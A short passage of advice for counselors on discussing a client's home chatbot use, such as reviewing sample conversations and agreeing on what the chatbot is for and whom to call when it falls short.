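A counselor can't supervise a chatbot that a client uses at home, but she can ask about it as routinely as she asks about alcohol or sleep. If the client is willing, he could show her a conversation that helped and one that didn't. They can then agree on what he will use the chatbot for and whom he will call when it isn't enough. If she reacts with alarm, he will probably keep using it and stop telling her.
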